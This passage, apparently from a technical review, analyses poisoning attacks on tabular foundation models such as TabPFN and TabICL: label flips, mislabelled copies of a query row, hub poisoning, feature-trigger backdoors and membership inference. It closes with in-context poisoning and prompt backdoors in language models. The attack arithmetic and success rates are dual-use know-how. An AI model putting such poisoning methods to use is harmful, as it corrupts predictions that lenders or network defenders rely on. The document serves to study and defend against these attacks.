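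To compare this condition with flipping, we can express the new row's weight relative to the old total of 1, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The new row's weight must then exceed the whole margin, whereas flipped rows need a combined weight of only half the margin. The inserted row needs more because it adds weight to one side without taking any from the other.

In the example, flipping row 1's label overturns the prediction, but inserting a copy of row 1 with a negative label does not, because the negative side's total weight would rise only to 0.59, against 0.81 for the positive side. A second copy would raise it to 0.99 and overturn the prediction. However, an attacker who inserts rows can also choose their features, and an exact copy of the query row may well get more weight than any genuine row.

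### Why more clean rows may not dilute a false one

Adding genuine rows to the context reduces the influence of a false row only to the extent that the new rows carry weight in the prediction, which depends on their similarity to the query.

In the loan example from the first section, with the Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, a false copy of the new applicant has a kernel value of 1. Row B, at a squared distance of 4, has a value of 0.135, so eight genuine loans like it would outweigh the copy. Row E, at a squared distance of 16, has a value of 0.0003, so it would take about 3,000 loans like it. It would take about 44 billion loans like row F. A bigger table helps only to the extent that it contains more cases close to the query.

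In ordinary softmax attention, enough low-scoring rows will together outweigh a high-scoring one. Suppose one row's score is higher than each of the others' by g. The other n − 1 rows then have a combined weight of (n − 1)e^(−g) relative to that row, which grows without limit as n increases. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, calls this *attention fading*. If g is 5, the top row's share of the attention is 60 per cent in a context of 100 rows, 13 per cent in a context of 1,000 and 1.5 per cent in a context of 10,000.

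Model developers regard attention fading as a defect, since it stops a model from finding the one relevant item in a long context. Nakanishi's remedy is to multiply every score by s log n, where s is a learned number. The combined weight of the other rows relative to the top row becomes

(n − 1) × n^(−sg)

which shrinks as the context grows if sg is greater than 1. So a row that leads all others by more than 1/s gains share when rows are added. With g = 5 and s = 0.43, its share is above 99 per cent at all three context sizes. If even the gap between the highest and lowest scores is below 1/s, the attention still spreads out.

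Scaling by log n is an older idea. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) reports that it made no significant difference to machine translation when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but helped when a model trained on short sentences had to translate long ones. Nakanishi found further support by training a small language model with a separate learned scaling factor for each context length. These factors grew roughly with the logarithm of the length.

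Recent tabular models use a more flexible version. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) replace s log n with a learned function of log n and multiply it by a factor between 0 and 2 that depends on the query. They tested it on a task that closely resembles the dilution problem. The context contained a single "anchor" row and four clusters of negative rows, and they measured accuracy on the 20 test points nearest to the anchor as they added negative rows. Without length-dependent scaling, accuracy fell, and with 15,000 negative rows the region assigned to the anchor collapsed. With the new scaling, the region shrank somewhat but still contained all 20 points, so accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

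The anchor's label was correct in that test, but the model cannot distinguish a correct label from a false one, so a poison row in the same position would presumably keep its influence too. Prior Labs uses the same scaling in TabPFN-3, both in the voting readout and in earlier attention layers. In these models, adding thousands of genuine but dissimilar rows may do little to weaken a poison row close to the query, and could even strengthen it. Measuring how often this happens would require experiments that add clean rows to a poisoned context. Adding genuine rows close to the query should still help, because they receive nearly as much attention as the poison row.

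### When the weights move

All these calculations assume that flipping a label doesn't change the other rows' relative weights. Joint label processing violates this assumption. Alparslan tested how much this can matter in TabPFN-3.5, which also has a voting readout, by replacing a randomly chosen context row with an exact copy of the query row that had the wrong label. For the predictions this overturned, the average weights were:

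| Share of the vote | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Poison row | – | 31% |
| Genuine rows with the wrong label | 11% | 45% |
| Genuine rows with the true label | 89% | 23% |

When A is 0.11, the condition for an inserted row requires a share of more than 44 per cent, but the copy got only 31 per cent. These figures are averages over many predictions, but averaging does not explain the discrepancy. The wrong label needs more than 50 per cent in each overturned prediction, so its average share across them must also exceed 50 per cent. With fixed weights, its new share can be at most A + t, which averages 42 per cent here. The copy replaced a single row in a context of at least 432 rows, so removing that row would rarely make up the difference. The weights must therefore have changed, and the genuine rows with the wrong label did end up with about four times their original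 share.

For these predictions, fixed-weight arithmetic overstates how safe the model is. The shift also favoured the attacker among the predictions that survived, as the genuine rows with the wrong label gained weight on every dataset with surviving predictions. With three copies, the arithmetic is correct for most overturned predictions despite the shift, because the copies account for 72 per cent of the vote on average.

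Alparslan inserted copies of the query row instead of flipping the labels of existing rows, so the error for the flip number may differ in size and even in direction.

When Nguyen and colleagues tested the models' default combinations of estimators on regression tasks, the combined predictions were not fixed-weight votes either. If the weights within each estimator were fixed, averaging the estimators' predicted probabilities would amount to one vote with the averaged weights, and the flip number would remain exact.

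## Testing the loss of accuracy when central rows are mislabelled

The flip number applies to one prediction. To lower a model's overall accuracy, an attacker has to overturn many predictions with the same false labels, so the best rows to mislabel are those that influence many query rows. To measure the loss of accuracy, researchers flip some context labels and check the model's predictions on test rows whose true labels they know.

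### Why some rows are near neighbours of many others

A *hub* is a context row that is a near neighbour of unusually many other rows. If a model relies on near neighbours, a false label on a hub adds a wrong vote to many predictions.

In a table with a single feature, no row can be much of a hub. The rows lie along a line, and a row can be among the ten nearest neighbours of at most 20 others, ten on each side. With more features this limit rises quickly, and rows near the centre of the data gain an advantage. The squared distance between a query row y and a context row x is

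|y − x|² = |y|² + |x|² − 2 y·x

where |x| is the distance of x from the centre. The first term is the same for every context row, so it has no effect on which one is nearest. The last term depends on both rows. But |x|² depends on the context row alone, so a row near the centre has a head start for every query.

Suppose the table has d independent features, each normally distributed with a variance of one. For a typical query, |x|² has a variance of 2d across the context rows, and 2y·x has a variance of 4d. A row's distance from the centre therefore accounts for a third of the variation in squared distance. With few features, this hardly matters, because most queries have some context rows very close by. With many features no row is close, and the head start often decides which rows count as nearest. For 1,000 rows and a very large number of features, the calculation gives:

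| Row's squared distance from the centre | Expected number of rows that have it among their ten nearest |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | 0.2 |
| Average | 2 |
| One standard deviation below average | 16 |
| Two standard deviations below average | 76 |

Hubs in real tables are probably less extreme, because data with correlated features vary in fewer independent directions. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, for example, Biloš and colleagues estimate that TabPFNv2's 192-entry row vectors have an intrinsic dimension of only about 4.4 at layer 9.

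### Finding the most damaging set of flips

An attacker who may flip 150 labels in a context of 1,000 rows has about 10¹⁸² sets to choose from. Picking the rows one at a time doesn't reliably find the best set, because the effect of each flip depends on the others. If five neighbours vote and all five have the correct label, the attacker has to flip three of them to change the result. Three flips may overturn dozens of predictions if they are in the same neighbourhood, but none if they are in different ones.

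Ihara Centurion and colleagues give an algorithm whose damage to nearest-neighbour voting comes within a chosen shortfall of the maximum. It is meant to save time by searching small clusters instead of the whole table. But even with two features, one voting neighbour and an allowed shortfall of half the rows, the proven limit on cluster size is in the billions of rows. For any real table, the guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a search through every possible set of flips. The researchers don't prove that every exact method must be slow, but they offer no practical one.

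Flipping hubs is a substitute that takes little computation. The attacker counts how often each row appears among the others' nearest neighbours, sorts the rows by this count and flips the labels at the top. This method ignores both how the flips combine and the existing labels. A hub whose label already disagrees with its neighbours' labels is already causing wrong predictions, so flipping it corrects some of them.

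### The hub-poisoning experiment

Biloš and colleagues tested this attack on 24 classification datasets, with five random splits of each. They flipped the labels of the top 15 per cent of hubs, which is about 18 labels in the smallest contexts and 240 in the largest. For comparison, they trained two conventional models on the same falsified labels: a neural network with two hidden layers, and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

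| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Loss in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 88.2% | 3.7 | 2.1 to 5.5 |
| TabICLv2 | 88.8% | 3.3 | 1.9 to 4.8 |
| Mitra | 88.1% | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| Neural network | 85.0% | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| XGBoost | 86.3% | 4.8 | 3.4 to 6.1 |

All five models lost accuracy, and none of the losses is plausibly due to chance. But the losses were small compared with the size of the attack. With 15 per cent of the labels false, TabPFNv2 still classified about 84.5 per cent of the test rows correctly.

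The measured loss of 3.7 points suggests that most TabPFNv2 predictions depend on more than one context row, provided that the flipped rows were at least as influential as the average row. If every prediction copied the label of one row, and hubs were copied as often as other rows, flipping 15 per cent of the labels would lower accuracy by 11 to 13 points, depending on how many wrong predictions the flips happened to correct. The loss would be larger if hubs were copied more often.

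The researchers also added false rows at the centre of a class. One description of this attack mentions a single mislabelled row, but the list of settings gives at least three per class. Whichever number was used, the three tabular foundation models lost only 0.2 to 0.3 points of accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero. With many independent features, a row at the exact centre of its class is an extreme hub, because its squared distance from a typical member is only half that between two typical members. If a model copied the label of the nearest row by raw distance, one such row could overturn most predictions for the class. Evidently none of these models gives a row that much weight merely for being central.

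### Is voting the weakness?

Biloš and colleagues interpret the hub-poisoning result as support for their account of how the models work. They write that vote-style readouts are "uniquely sensitive" to false labels on hubs, and elsewhere they extend this claim to readouts that compare class averages. Their evidence is that TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 lost more accuracy than the neural network.

The comparison with XGBoost suggests otherwise. XGBoost does not predict by a vote among context rows, yet it lost more accuracy than any of the tabular foundation models. It also lost more in two further runs. On 49 datasets, XGBoost lost 4.6 points and TabPFNv2 lost 2.6. On 16 datasets with categorical columns, XGBoost and LightGBM, a similar tree-based model, lost about five points each, compared with 2.4 for TabPFNv2 and 2.8 for TabICLv2.

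The losses do not match the readouts either. TabICLv2 has no recoverable attention vote but lost nearly as much accuracy as TabPFNv2. Mitra is closer to a voting model but lost only as much as the neural network, with identical intervals.

The differences on which the claim depends are also small, at 0.9 points for TabPFNv2 and 0.5 for TabICLv2, and the intervals overlap heavily. The differences could still be real, because all the models faced the same datasets and some datasets are harder to attack than others. The right calculation would take the difference in loss between two models on each dataset and put an interval around the average difference. The study's significance test instead compares attacks within each model, and shows that hub poisoning and a distortion of the feature values together do more damage than two milder attacks.

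A simpler explanation is that models which fit local patterns lose more accuracy when false labels are concentrated in one region. A linear model, which fits one trend to the whole table, should lose less. In a separate run on 49 datasets, a linear baseline lost 1.2 points and the two versions of Mitra lost 2.1 and 2.2. These results fit both this explanation and the original claim, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

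### Which rows counted as hubs

It is also unclear how closely the flipped rows match the ones the models rely on, because the study defines a hub in three ways:

- The main text describes the rows that lie closest, on average, to all other rows.
- The appendix on the attacks describes rows with the smallest average distance to their nearest neighbours.
- The list of settings gives the number of times a row appears among other rows' nearest neighbours, using the cosine similarity of the vectors at layer 9.

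These definitions can select different rows. For example, a row in a tight cluster at the edge of the data is close to its nearest neighbours but far from most other rows. Only the third definition counts how many rows have the hub as a neighbour.

None of the three measures how much attention a row receives, although the study elsewhere describes hub poisoning as flipping the labels of the "most-attended" points. Even the third is a poor proxy for attention in TabPFNv2. A vote of the five nearest neighbours by layer-9 cosine similarity matches the model's prediction on only 56 per cent of test rows, compared with 81 per cent when the neighbours are chosen by raw feature distance. A hub in the layer-9 vectors may therefore have little influence on TabPFNv2's predictions, and flipping the labels of the rows that receive the most attention could do considerably more damage than the experiment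 showed.

The study's most important omission is a control that flips the same number of labels at random. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 3.7-point loss comes from choosing hubs and how much from falsifying 15 per cent of the labels. The closest comparison in the study is an attack that flips the labels of rows near the boundary between classes. It lowered the accuracy of TabPFNv2 by 1.7 points, TabICLv2 by 1.2 and the neural network by 2.9. But this attack flips the label of every row within a set distance of the boundary, rather than a fixed share of labels, so the number of false labels probably differs.

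### Relabelling attacks as harmless traffic

In their attack on network traffic records, Nassiri and colleagues flipped labels only from malicious to benign. They used two collections, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. Each context had 2,000 rows, half of them malicious, and each test set had 1,000 rows. The table gives the average accuracy over five trials.

| Labels flipped | TabPFN-2.5, CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL, CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5, N-BaIoT | TabICL, N-BaIoT |
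|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 99.1% | – | – |
| 10% | 99.6% | 99.2% | – | – |
| 20% | 98.9% | 88.2% | 99.6% | 86.9% |

With a clean context, both models classify about 99.8 per cent of the CIC-IDS2017 test rows correctly. At the highest rate of mislabelling, TabPFN-2.5 lost about one percentage point and TabICL lost more than eleven. TabICL's average loss is uncertain because it comes from only a few trials, with a standard deviation of about seven points between them. Still, TabICL was the more fragile model on both datasets. This is further evidence against voting as the main weakness, since TabICL, unlike TabPFN-2.5, doesn't vote.

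XGBoost, which the researchers trained on the clean labels, kept an accuracy of 99.8 per cent throughout. This result confirms that the false context labels caused the losses in the other models, but it does not show that a conventional model would have lost less accuracy if given the same false labels.

In another test, they filled up to 20 per cent of the context with correctly labelled rows that lay unusually close to the other class. Accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 stayed between 99.4 and 99.8 per cent for both models. An unusual selection of genuine rows therefore harmed TabICL far less than false labels did.

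It isn't entirely clear how many labels the highest rate, 20 per cent, represents. For a backdoor attack in the same study, the percentage refers to the whole context. If it does here too, 20 per cent is 400 labels, or 40 per cent of the malicious rows. If the percentage refers only to the malicious rows, 20 per cent is 200 labels.

The difference matters for estimating how many rows TabPFN-2.5 effectively uses. Suppose the flips were random, half of the test rows were malicious and all the new errors were on those rows. A loss of one point then means that the model misclassified about 2 per cent of them. An equal vote of nine malicious neighbours would have that error rate if one label in five were false. If two in five were false, the vote would need about a hundred neighbours. Both numbers are higher than the limit of 5.8 effective rows that the attention entropy implies for a typical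 TabPFNv2 prediction. The newer version or the easier data may explain this, or the model may spread its weights over more rows when labels conflict.

### Why the direction of the flips matters

Let s be the share of a query's vote that genuine labels give to "malicious". If an attacker relabels a fraction r of the malicious rows as benign, the expected share becomes

s(1 − r)

The prediction is now "malicious" only if s is above 1/(2(1 − r)), which is 62.5 per cent when r is 0.2 and 83 per cent when r is 0.4. The attack therefore changes only the predictions for doubtful cases. Nearly every row in the two traffic datasets is a clear case, which may be why TabPFN-2.5 lost so little accuracy. The same attack would probably reduce accuracy more on a harder dataset.

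Random label errors that affect both classes equally shrink the expected margin between the classes but don't change which class is expected to win. They overturn a prediction only when too many of them happen to fall on the rows that influence it.

Like random errors, a one-way attack leaves the ranking of the expected shares unchanged, because it multiplies each of them by the same factor. Hu and Ghelichi found no drop in ROC-AUC under random label errors, but this measure depends only on how the model ranks the test rows. It can therefore stay the same even when a one-way attack makes many predictions wrong. In the traffic experiment, for example, a model could rank every malicious record above every benign one and still classify a third of the malicious records as benign.

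Hu and Ghelichi tested no other model, so their result doesn't show that TabPFN handles noise unusually well. A much simpler model might have done the same, since there were only two useful features and 6,000 rows to average over. They did find that TabPFN kept most of its attention on the two useful features, even with 35 per cent of the labels wrong.

### How fragile predictions can hide behind stable accuracy

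Accuracy can fall only slightly even when individual predictions are very fragile. Suppose that for each of 1,000 query rows, a different context row holds 60 per cent of the vote. An attacker can then overturn any chosen prediction by flipping one label, but each flip overturns only one prediction, so ten false labels lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. Because each row's influence is local, the average loss is small and a targeted attack needs few false labels.

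The drop in accuracy also understates how many predictions change, because some changes cancel out. If 60 correct predictions in 1,000 become wrong and 23 wrong ones become correct, accuracy falls by 3.7 points, although 83 predictions have changed. A lender relying on these predictions would have made a different decision on 83 applicants.

Averaging over datasets makes the loss look smaller still. One of the 24 datasets in the hub-poisoning experiment has random labels, so no model can do better than chance on it and no attack can lower accuracy much. In another, the most common class makes up 92 per cent of the rows, so a model can score 92 per cent by always predicting that class. Low average losses on such data are weak evidence about datasets where the labels carry information that an attacker can corrupt.

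### Controls for a sound test

An accuracy test can still show whether some rows matter more than others across a whole table. For that, it needs the following:

1. *Random flips in equal number.* They should have the same class proportions as the chosen flips and use the same data splits. Only the additional loss is due to the choice of rows. In the hub-poisoning experiment, this control would have taken 120 more runs per model.
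2. *Several ways of choosing rows.* The test should compare hubs by raw distance, hubs by the model's own vectors and the rows with the most attention averaged over many queries. Flipping the least-attended rows as well would show whether the attention weights identify influential rows at all.
3. *Baselines trained on the same false labels.* A plain nearest-neighbour vote is useful because its mechanism is known, and a linear model because it has no local neighbourhoods. A baseline trained on clean labels cannot replace either.
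4. *A range of attack sizes, given as numbers of labels.* A result for 15 per cent of the context does not show what three false labels can do, and three may be all that an attacker can falsify without anyone noticing.
5. *Paired comparisons between models.* The interval should describe the difference in loss on the same datasets.
6. *Changes in individual predictions.* The test should count the predictions that changed in each direction and report the errors for each class. A one-way attack can leave the benign class untouched while the model misses a large share of the malicious one.

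## Testing whether one chosen prediction can be overturned

An accuracy test can easily miss an attack on a single prediction. To measure that risk, researchers pick one query row, falsify a few context rows for that query alone and see whether its prediction changes. Repeating this for many query rows gives the *attack success rate*, the share of initially correct predictions that become wrong.

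Alparslan ran this test on TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5 in late 2026, using a very simple attack. The attacker overwrites one to five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the query row, all given the wrong label.

### One false copy is often enough

The experiment used 30 public datasets with two classes and only numerical features. Alparslan took at most 3,000 rows from each and split them into five parts. Each part in turn supplied the query rows while the other four formed the context, which had between 432 and 2,400 rows. Before the attack, TabICLv2 classified 1,307 of the 1,480 query rows correctly and TabPFN-3.5 classified 1,316. The attack's success rates cover only these correctly classified rows.

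On average across the datasets, one false copy overturned 53 per cent of the correct predictions in TabICLv2 and 65 per cent in TabPFN-3.5. Two copies overturned 79 and 90 per cent, and three overturned 94 and 97 per cent. Five copies, which make up at most 1.2 per cent of the context, overturned 99 per cent in both models.

A duplicate of the query row might change a model's prediction whatever its label, so Alparslan repeated every attack with the same copies in the same positions but with the true label. These copies overturned only one prediction in the whole experiment, which shows that the attacks work because of the false label rather than the duplication. A single correctly labelled copy also corrected 79 per cent of TabICLv2's wrong predictions and 84 per cent of TabPFN-3.5's.

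The attack changed the ROC-AUC on the other test rows by at most 0.001 on average and by about 0.01 on the worst dataset. An operator who monitors overall performance would hardly notice. However, ROC-AUC covers up to 600 rows and depends only on their ranking, so a few close neighbours of the query row could also have changed class without visibly affecting it.

### Why some datasets resist

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for six of them.

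| Dataset | TabICLv2, one copy | TabPFN-3.5, one copy | TabICLv2, three copies | TabPFN-3.5, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eeg-eye-state | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| stock | 92 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| climate-model | 25 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| credit | 3 | 15 | 90 | 73 |
| puma8NH | 0 | 24 | 12 | 100 |
| Pulsar-Dataset | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The credit dataset is the closest to the lender's situation in the first section. One false copy rarely overturns a prediction there, but three usually do, so resistance to a single copy offers little protection if the attacker can write three just as easily. The main exception is TabICLv2 on puma8NH, where even four copies overturned only 62 per cent of the predictions.

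TabPFN-3.5's voting weights may explain the differences. On the four datasets where a correctly labelled copy of the query row received the least weight, about 2 per cent or less, one false copy overturned at most 24 per cent of the predictions. On the five datasets where it received the most, more than 20 per cent, one false copy overturned at least 98 per cent. If the model spreads its attention over hundreds of similar rows, an exact copy gets only a small share of the vote. One exception is a card-fraud dataset, where a correct copy received only 3.5 per cent of the weight, yet the attack worked 63 per cent of the time.

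Genuine duplicates also make a prediction harder to overturn. For 17 query rows, the context contained at least one exact duplicate with the true label. One false copy overturned none of the predictions for these rows, and five false copies overturned only those for rows with three duplicates or fewer. Of the 14 TabICLv2 predictions that withstood five false copies, 11 were for rows with a genuine duplicate. For TabPFN-3.5, it was 10 out of 12.

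An attacker who can change labels could remove this protection by finding the genuine duplicate and falsifying its label, which would also create a false copy. Alparslan's attacker overwrites rows at random, so the experiment may understate what a careful attacker can do. Most query rows have no duplicate, however, and for those an attacker who can only relabel existing rows would have to use less similar ones. Alparslan did not test how many that would take.

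### What the number of copies reveals

The protection that duplicates provide also creates a privacy problem. If a person's record is already in the context, it takes more mislabelled copies to overturn the prediction for that record. An outsider can guess whether the record is there by counting the copies needed.

Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, turned this into a *membership inference* test, which is a test of whether a particular record is in a model's context. They built 128 sample contexts, half with the record and half without, and counted how many mislabelled copies each needed before the prediction changed. They then checked which group's counts were more like the count for the real context. Over five datasets, the test reached an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities gets 0.73 without adding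 any rows and 0.96 after adding 20 mislabelled copies.

A defender can also use this count. It is the equivalent of the flip number for inserted rows, but the analyst measures it by running the model instead of calculating it from the weights, so it is correct even if the weights shift. Testing up to five copies takes five extra predictions per query row.

Wahdany and colleagues also propose a defence against membership tests. They divide the context among several copies of the model, have the copies label artificial rows by a noisy vote, and use only those rows as the new context. Membership tests then did little better than guessing. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across classes, fell from 76.7 to 71.2 per cent under a loose privacy setting and to 55.6 per cent under a strict one. Each genuine row can influence only one copy's votes, so the method might also weaken false labels,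 but the experiments did not test this.

### In TabPFN-3.5, the other rows change weight

A single false copy can overturn a TabPFN-3.5 prediction even when the copy has a smaller share of the vote than the fixed-weight condition for an inserted row requires. This happens because the genuine rows with the wrong label also gain weight.

The copy was the heaviest row in 83 per cent of the overturned predictions, but it held more than half the vote in only 11 per cent of them. Alparslan compares it to a catalyst because it gives other rows the weight it lacks. How much it depends on those rows varies by dataset. On a banknote dataset, the copy held 64 per cent of the vote and the genuine rows with the wrong label held 12 per cent. On a wine dataset, the copy held about 20 per cent and those genuine rows held 77 per cent.

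The control gives more direct evidence that labels affect weights. With the true label, the same copy received 12 per cent of the vote on average. With the false label, it received 31 per cent in the overturned predictions and 16 per cent in those that survived. The features and the size of the context were identical, so the label must have made the difference. Flip numbers calculated from clean weights may therefore be inaccurate, because falsifying a row's label may increase its weight.

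Nguyen and colleagues had shown such joint label processing only for regression, and these measurements extend the finding to classification. The false label could shift the weights by changing the query row's vector, so that it better matches the rows of the wrong class, or by changing the vectors of the context rows. Alparslan recorded the final weights without intervening in the network, so the measurements cannot distinguish between the two.

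With three copies, the true label kept only 4 per cent of the vote in the overturned predictions. Because the model's output looks confident, sending uncertain predictions to a human reviewer would miss most of the overturned ones.

### In TabICLv2, the query row's vector turns

TabICLv2 has no vote to inspect, but the class-average rule reproduces most of its predictions on clean data. Under that rule, one mislabeled row among hundreds should hardly affect a prediction.

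The averages did stay almost where they were. Alparslan compared their directions before and after the attack using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, and found average similarities of 0.998 or more. The query row's own vector turned much further. In the overturned predictions, its cosine similarity with its original direction was 0.78 after one copy, a turn of about 39 degrees, and 0.51 after five. Before the attack, about one of the query row's 25 nearest genuine rows had the wrong label. After one copy, about 21 of the 25 had the wrong label in the overturned predictions, compared with about 7 in those that survived.

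TabICLv2's readout receives only this vector, so a prediction cannot change unless the vector does. Where the vector moved is therefore more informative than the fact that it moved. On average, the vectors of overturned query rows ended up closer to the average of the wrong class, while those of surviving rows stayed closer to the average of the true class. The pattern is less reliable for individual rows, since about a quarter of those overturned by one copy were still closer to the true class.

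The class-average rule therefore still describes TabICLv2 fairly well after an attack, but it is a poor way to forecast an attack's effect. Applying the rule to clean vectors assumes that the query row's position stays fixed, but the attack moves it.

### Trained models can be just as vulnerable

Alparslan also trained three conventional models on each poisoned context. One false copy overturned 98.7 per cent of correct predictions in a random forest, 52 per cent in CatBoost (a tree-based model similar to XGBoost) and 1.8 per cent in a logistic regression.

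The random forest's result follows from its design. The algorithm grows each of the 100 trees on a random resample of the table, which has about a 63 per cent chance of including any given row, and keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single class. The query row always lands in the same leaf as its exact copy, so about 63 of the trees predict the false label, a majority. One copy failed to overturn 16 predictions, all for query rows that had a genuine duplicate.

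Logistic regression is at the other extreme because it fits one linear trend to the whole table. A single false copy changed its probability for the true label by a median of 0.3 percentage points. However, it cannot fit local patterns, and its average ROC-AUC on clean data was 0.885, compared with about 0.96 for the two tabular foundation models. On some tables the gap is small. On the codrna dataset, logistic regression reached 0.988 against TabPFN-3.5's 0.994. Even five false copies overturned none of its predictions on that dataset, while three copies overturned all the predictions of both foundation models.

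The vulnerability thus comes from relying on nearby rows, whether a model does so through training or through its context. But these models do not all fail on the same data. On the wilt dataset, one copy overturned 73 per cent of CatBoost's predictions and at most 2 per cent of the foundation models'. On phoneme, it overturned 23 per cent of CatBoost's predictions and 98 per cent of each foundation model's. These comparisons are weak evidence of which type of model is safer in general, since Alparslan chose datasets on which the foundation models perform well and left every model at its default settings.

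### Sound inference from forged evidence?

Alparslan concludes that the foundation models infer soundly and that only their evidence is false. The prediction moves towards whichever label the copy carries, more copies have a stronger effect, and genuine duplicates counteract false ones. Alparslan sees no reason to expect this pattern from faulty inference.

However, almost any method that averages nearby labels would behave like that, including one that gives a single row far too much weight. The observations show that the models respond to evidence in the right direction, but not that they respond by the right amount.

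How much one identical case should count depends on how noisy the labels are. If the features fully determine the outcome, one identical case is enough to predict it. If people with identical records often have different outcomes, it should count for much less. Suppose what the lender knows about a type of applicant amounts to ten comparable loans, nine of them repaid. One more default lowers the repayment rate from 90 to 82 per cent, so the lender should still predict repayment.

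Some of the results look more like excessive trust. On the jannis dataset, TabPFN-3.5 classified only 32 of the 50 chosen query rows correctly before the attack, so its evidence was either noisy or hard to interpret. One false copy overturned all 32. On wilt, where its ROC-AUC was 0.994, one copy overturned almost no predictions. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a model might reasonably treat jannis as a complicated pattern with little noise. A better test would use synthetic data with a known error rate, so that researchers could calculate the correct probabilities and compare them with the model's.

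In a table of continuous measurements, three identical rows are more likely to be one case entered three times than three separate cases, so a careful analyst would count them as little more than one observation. The foundation models evidently give the copies more weight than that, since the success rate rises steeply from one copy to three.

If the models give single rows too much weight, an operator could limit that weight and lose little accuracy, but if the weights are about right, any such limit will make some clean predictions worse.

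### When a single row can force any prediction

A mathematical result goes further than these experiments, but for a much simpler model. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024), the researchers studied a transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax, trained to predict numbers from linear relationships. Such a model in effect takes one step of gradient descent on its context. With M context rows, its prediction has the form

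ŷ = (1/M) × Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · Wx)

where x is the query row, xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and label of context row i, and W is a matrix fixed by training. Every label enters the sum multiplied by a constant. To obtain any prediction y* they like, an attacker who controls row j solves for its label:

yⱼ = [M y* − Σᵢ≠ⱼ yᵢ (xᵢ · Wx)] / (xⱼ · Wx)

One row is therefore enough unless the denominator is exactly zero, which has probability zero for the normally distributed features in the theorem.

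The theorem requires labels to be numbers with no upper limit. If a row's label is multiplied by 0.01 in the prediction, the attacker must change the label by 500 to move the prediction by 5. In classification, the attacker can only switch a label from one class to another, so a row in a vote with fixed weights can never contribute more than its weight. The theorem therefore shows a risk for regression with unchecked labels, but not that one flipped class label can overturn any prediction.

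Anwar and colleagues also attacked larger transformers, similar in design to the language model GPT-2, with 40 context rows. They used the models' gradients to search for the most effective false values. Changing the features of one row was enough to bring the prediction close to the attacker's target, but changing only labels generally required several rows. The researchers picked the rows to change at random, so an attacker who starts with the most influential rows might need fewer.

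Training the models on falsified contexts made them more robust, but for label attacks it also moderately reduced accuracy on clean data. Longer contexts helped against a fixed number of altered rows, but not against a fixed proportion. Attacks designed for one large model often failed on another that differed only in the random starting point of its training. An exact copy of the query row depends less on such details, since it worked on two quite different tabular models without any optimisation.

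### Bringing the query row to the poison rows

Alparslan's attacker places poison rows where the query row is. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead places poison rows in an unusual part of the table and later alters query rows so that they fall there.

Nassiri and colleagues tested this on their network traffic data. They took 10 rows of a 2,000-row context, set certain features to ten standard deviations above the mean, and labelled the rows as benign. They made the same change to the features of malicious query rows. On the CIC-IDS2017 data, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9 per cent of these queries as benign and TabICL 99.7 per cent. On N-BaIoT, the figures were 100 and 99.7 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered traffic hardly changed, even when they altered a fifth of the context.

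These success rates reveal little about label flipping alone, because the attack also changes the features of both the context rows and the query rows. The extreme values probably make the ten poison rows by far the closest matches for any altered query, which leaves genuine rows with little influence. The attacker can reuse the same poison rows for any number of queries, but has to control the features of each query, and values ten standard deviations from the mean are easy to spot.

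XGBoost classified none of the altered malicious rows as benign, but here too Nassiri and colleagues had trained it on clean data.

### Mislabelled examples in language models

A language model given labelled examples in its prompt can also use what it learned in training about the meanings of words like "positive" and "negative". TabPFN and TabICL receive each class only as an arbitrary code, so they can infer what it stands for only from the context.

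This knowledge makes a language model harder to redirect. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (*Semantic Anchors*, 2025) describes experiments with eight small language models. For one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on eight classification tasks was 69.5 per cent without examples and 79.3 per cent with eight correctly labelled ones. Inverting all the labels lowered accuracy, and more inverted examples generally lowered it further. But the model never learned to apply the inverted labels consistently, so the false examples did not give the attacker control over its answers.

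The closest counterpart to Alparslan's copies is a test in *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025). The researchers put the text to be classified into the prompt as one of the examples, with either its correct label or a random one, and checked whether the model copied the label. They treat a failure to copy as a sign that the label may be wrong. This can only work if the model can predict the right label without relying on the one in the prompt, which is plausible for emotions in a sentence but much less so for whether a loan will be repaid.

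*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) notes that random labels in prompts sometimes have little effect, while in other cases models learn unfamiliar labels from the examples and lose accuracy when those labels are corrupted. The study changes the labels of examples retrieved for their similarity to the query. It compares the language model with a plain nearest-neighbour vote over the same examples, which is a good way to separate the effect of the labels from the model's prior knowledge.

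Attackers can also change the example texts and keep every label correct. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) replaced words with synonyms, changed single characters or added short strings. They chose the changes that most distorted the internal values of an openly available model, without knowing which model the victim would use. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 10 per cent. The attack was untargeted, and checking the labels would not reveal it. Backdoors also work in prompts. According to *ICLShield* (2025), a language model learns both the real task and the attacker's trigger from the poisoned examples, and both influence its answer.

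There is some evidence that mislabelled copies change a language model's predictions on loan records. Wahdany and colleagues converted the German Credit dataset into text and ran their copy-counting test on two language models. The test reached an AUC of 0.74 for Gemini and 0.73 for OLMo, compared with 0.88 for TabPFN-2.5. If the copies had never overturned a prediction, there would have been nothing to count, and the test could not have done better than guessing.

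## Limiting the weight a single row can carry

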